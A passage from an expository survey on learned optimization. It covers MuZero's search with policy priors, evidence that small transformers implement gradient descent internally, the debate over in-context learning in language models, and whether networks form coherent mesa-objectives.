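where Q is the action's estimated value, N is how often the search has tried it, ΣN is the total for all actions and c is about 1.25. After 100 simulations, an untried action with a prior of 0.5 gets a bonus of about 6.3, while one with a prior of 0.01 gets about 0.13. The search therefore seldom tries actions that the policy network considers unlikely.

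He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout. They first compared the model's predicted rewards with the real ones. For the agent's own policy, predictions a few steps ahead were very accurate, but errors grew with the number of steps. They then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions for the pole task and four for the other two. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. On the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training also badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later.

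To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues ran the search with and without the policy prior. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model so that the results would depend on the model's quality.

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Planning horizon (steps) | 16 | 128 | 32 |
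| Search without the prior | works to some degree | fails | fails |
| Search with the prior, compared with the prior alone | better | better | no better |

On the pole task, the same free search did much better with the true model, so the poor results there came from the learned model. He et al. also found that, with the prior, the search considered plans closer to the agent's usual actions, and the model's errors on those plans were smaller. They conclude that the prior both saves time and keeps the search where the model is accurate.

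This fits the view that training produces a combination of objective and solver. A freer search exposes errors in MuZero's model that the usual search avoids. These errors come from limited data, and the model was not trained through the search, which suggests that the mismatch does not depend on backpropagating through a solver. Additional simulations with the prior improved performance, so more search was not harmful in itself. The complete system, with its value network, also did substantially better with planning than without it throughout training. The study covers three fairly small environments, and its authors warn against applying its conclusions directly to other kinds of learned model.

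### Gradient descent inside small transformers

In MuZero, people wrote the search. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, looked for one that training had produced. They trained transformers to predict the next element of number sequences generated by

sₜ₊₁ = W∗sₜ + noise

with a new random matrix W∗ for every sequence. A network cannot memorize the answer under these conditions, because it has to work out the current W∗ from the elements it has seen. The natural way to do this is to find the matrix Φ that minimizes

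Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

where the sum runs over the pairs seen so far. The researchers proved that a single layer of linear attention, with suitable weights, can take one gradient step on this loss. Here Φ is not stored anywhere as a weight. It exists only implicitly, in the activations of the network.

Training produced almost exactly this algorithm. A one-layer network reached the same loss as one gradient step with the best step size and starting matrix, and its weights had the predicted pattern. In deeper linear networks, a formula with 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 trained parameters with hardly any loss of accuracy. This formula was hard to interpret, so the researchers also trained simple linear decoders on the activations. The decoders predicted the next element with increasing accuracy from later layers, as expected if each layer improved the estimate. They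 also recovered a quantity that a fast least-squares solver would need to compute.

Ordinary transformers gave similar results. Their first layer joined neighbouring elements into pairs, which gave the later layers a training set. After that, the errors of networks with three and seven attention layers closely matched those of three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm, respectively. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the networks, which makes the match more convincing.

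This internal objective does well on some of the tests applied to optimization layers. It is legible because it is a familiar formula, and for fully observed linear systems its minimum is the maximum-likelihood estimate of W∗. Its transfer to other tasks is more limited. When von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks regression problems as a list x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, the networks used the examples to improve their predictions. But the first layer still joined every pair of neighbours, so it paired each label yᵢ with the next input xᵢ₊₁ as well as with its own input xᵢ, which adds n − 1 false pairs to the objective for n examples. The predictions were worse than those of proper regression, and the error briefly rose before it fell. Training a special separator to place between examples improved the predictions considerably.

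Solver independence is harder to test because the layers are the solver, and researchers can't simply run more of them. A two-layer network with an exact least-squares layer performed best, which is consistent with the proposed objective. But the researchers trained that network separately, so they did not test a stronger solver on an objective another network had already learned.

The one-layer case also leaves some doubt about which objective the network uses. If the starting matrix is zero, one gradient step on the least-squares loss Lₜ gives exactly the same matrix as one step on the inner-product loss used in some test-time training layers. The inner-product loss has no minimum, so the results would be completely different if the steps continued. The evidence for least squares therefore comes mainly from networks with more layers or a nonzero starting matrix, where the two losses give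 different predictions.

An earlier paper by the same group had reported similar results for transformers trained directly on regression problems, and it started an argument about terminology. In the discussion quoted in the forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a commenter called davidad described the work as strong evidence "that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another, nostalgebraist, replied that the networks compute one function that happens to equal the gradient step for squared error, and that they do not implement gradient descent in general because they could not switch to a different loss. Nostalgebraist argued that if this counts as optimization, one can describe any program as an optimizer by choosing an objective that its behaviour maximizes.

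Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, so the objection has some force. Still, the deeper networks in the later paper gradually reduce a specific error on new data, which a bottle cap does not do. They optimize only the fit of a matrix to numbers already seen. Most worries about mesa-optimizers concern systems that choose actions for their effects on the world, and these experiments provide no direct evidence about such systems.

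### From toy sequences to language models

Large language models can also learn from examples in a prompt without changing their weights, an ability called in-context learning. *Learning without training* (2025) calls implicit gradient descent a prominent hypothesis about how this works. Critics object that most of the evidence comes from much simpler systems. The forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* argues that the early work seems to promise an explanation of models like GPT but studies small networks, usually with one layer, on toy data.

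In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the claim that some transformer weights implement gradient descent from the claim that ordinary language training produces such weights. Much of the early evidence supports only the first claim, because researchers either constructed the weights by hand or trained the network on the same type of problem they used to test it. Von Oswald and colleagues later addressed this in part by training only on next-element prediction, but their sequences were still far simpler than language.

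Shen and colleagues also compared the hand-made weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. In a model of that size, over 99.99 percent of the entries in the hand-made key and query matrices would be zero, while LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because rotating the coordinates a network uses to represent its tokens can fill a sparse matrix with nonzero entries without changing what the network computes, just as SATNet's clause matrix could change without affecting its answers.

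Shen and colleagues' argument from the order of examples is stronger. Gradient descent on an average loss gives the same result regardless of the order of the examples, but language models are sensitive to order. Shen and colleagues confirmed this on a news classification task by giving LLaMA-7B eight examples in ten different orders. The result rules out a simple equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent on the average loss, but not every internal optimization. A network that also pairs each label with the next input, as von Oswald and colleagues' transformers did, would be sensitive to order too. Shen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning LLaMA on the examples changed its output probabilities differently than putting them in the prompt did. They regard the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

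More recent work has not settled the matter. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, gave the same examples to three language models, a logistic regression classifier, which learns by gradient descent, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which classifies by a vote among the most similar examples. Averaged over six datasets, the language models' answers matched those of nearest neighbours slightly more often than those of logistic regression. With ten examples, all the methods classified news topics with 88 or 89 percent accuracy. On film reviews, the language models scored 90 to 93 percent and the classifiers 72 to 73, probably because the language models also use what they learned in training.

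Agreement between outputs is limited evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm, especially when the two classifiers perform so similarly. Narnoli and Surdeanu also note that a more complex gradient-based classifier might give a different result. The earlier work they survey is mixed. In a 2025 study by Zhou and co-authors, rare examples influenced language models more than common ones, which suggests learning from errors, but Deutch and co-authors found only a weak correlation between in-context learning and gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues had found evidence against nearest-neighbour matching in their own transformers. Such matching needs strongly nonlinear attention, but the later attention layers behaved almost linearly on high-dimensional data. The algorithm may therefore depend on the task and the training data.

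### How far the analogy holds

In some ways, optimization layers make identifying a learned objective look easier than it would be in an ordinary network. The solver in a layer is known and its objective has a fixed place, so researchers can plot the energy, run ten times as many steps or substitute an exact solver. An ordinary network may have no clear boundary between solver and objective. It may also improve its answers without minimizing any single function, as the equilibrium networks for images and the learning rule discovered on Atari games may do. In that case, it would have no definite mesa-objective.

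In other ways, the layers may exaggerate the problem. Many of the failures come from networks trained with one solver, one starting point and a fixed number of steps. A general-purpose network might handle varied tasks and compute for longer on some inputs than on others. If the same objective has to work with different amounts of search, shortcuts that depend on one particular amount become less useful. The energy-based language model benefited from extra steps only when its training varied both the number and size of the steps. Von Oswald and colleagues' transformers, which were given a new matrix in every sequence, learned a textbook objective.

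Hubinger and colleagues argue, however, that complex environments also increase the pressure towards proxies, which are easier to optimize than the base objective and usually lead to the same actions. Humans, for instance, look for food and avoid pain without calculating how this affects the spread of their genes. The best reward for agents with short lives penalized thirst for a similar reason, although drinking did not count towards their success. Such an objective may work with many solvers in familiar conditions but fail when the proxy no longer leads to the intended result.

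Researchers who expect coherent mesa-objectives argue mostly from the usefulness of search, which adapts to new situations and, as a general procedure, can be a shorter description of good behaviour than a long list of rules. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Results from He and colleagues give some reason for doubt even where the search is explicit. They speculate that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, and that the model's ability to find better plans is limited.

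Those who follow nostalgebraist would want to see a researcher redirect a network's internal search by changing the part that represents its objective. If the same machinery then optimized for the new objective competently, it would make sense to treat the objective and the solver as separate. Von Oswald and colleagues' experiments do not show this, because squared error is built into the weights that perform the optimization steps.
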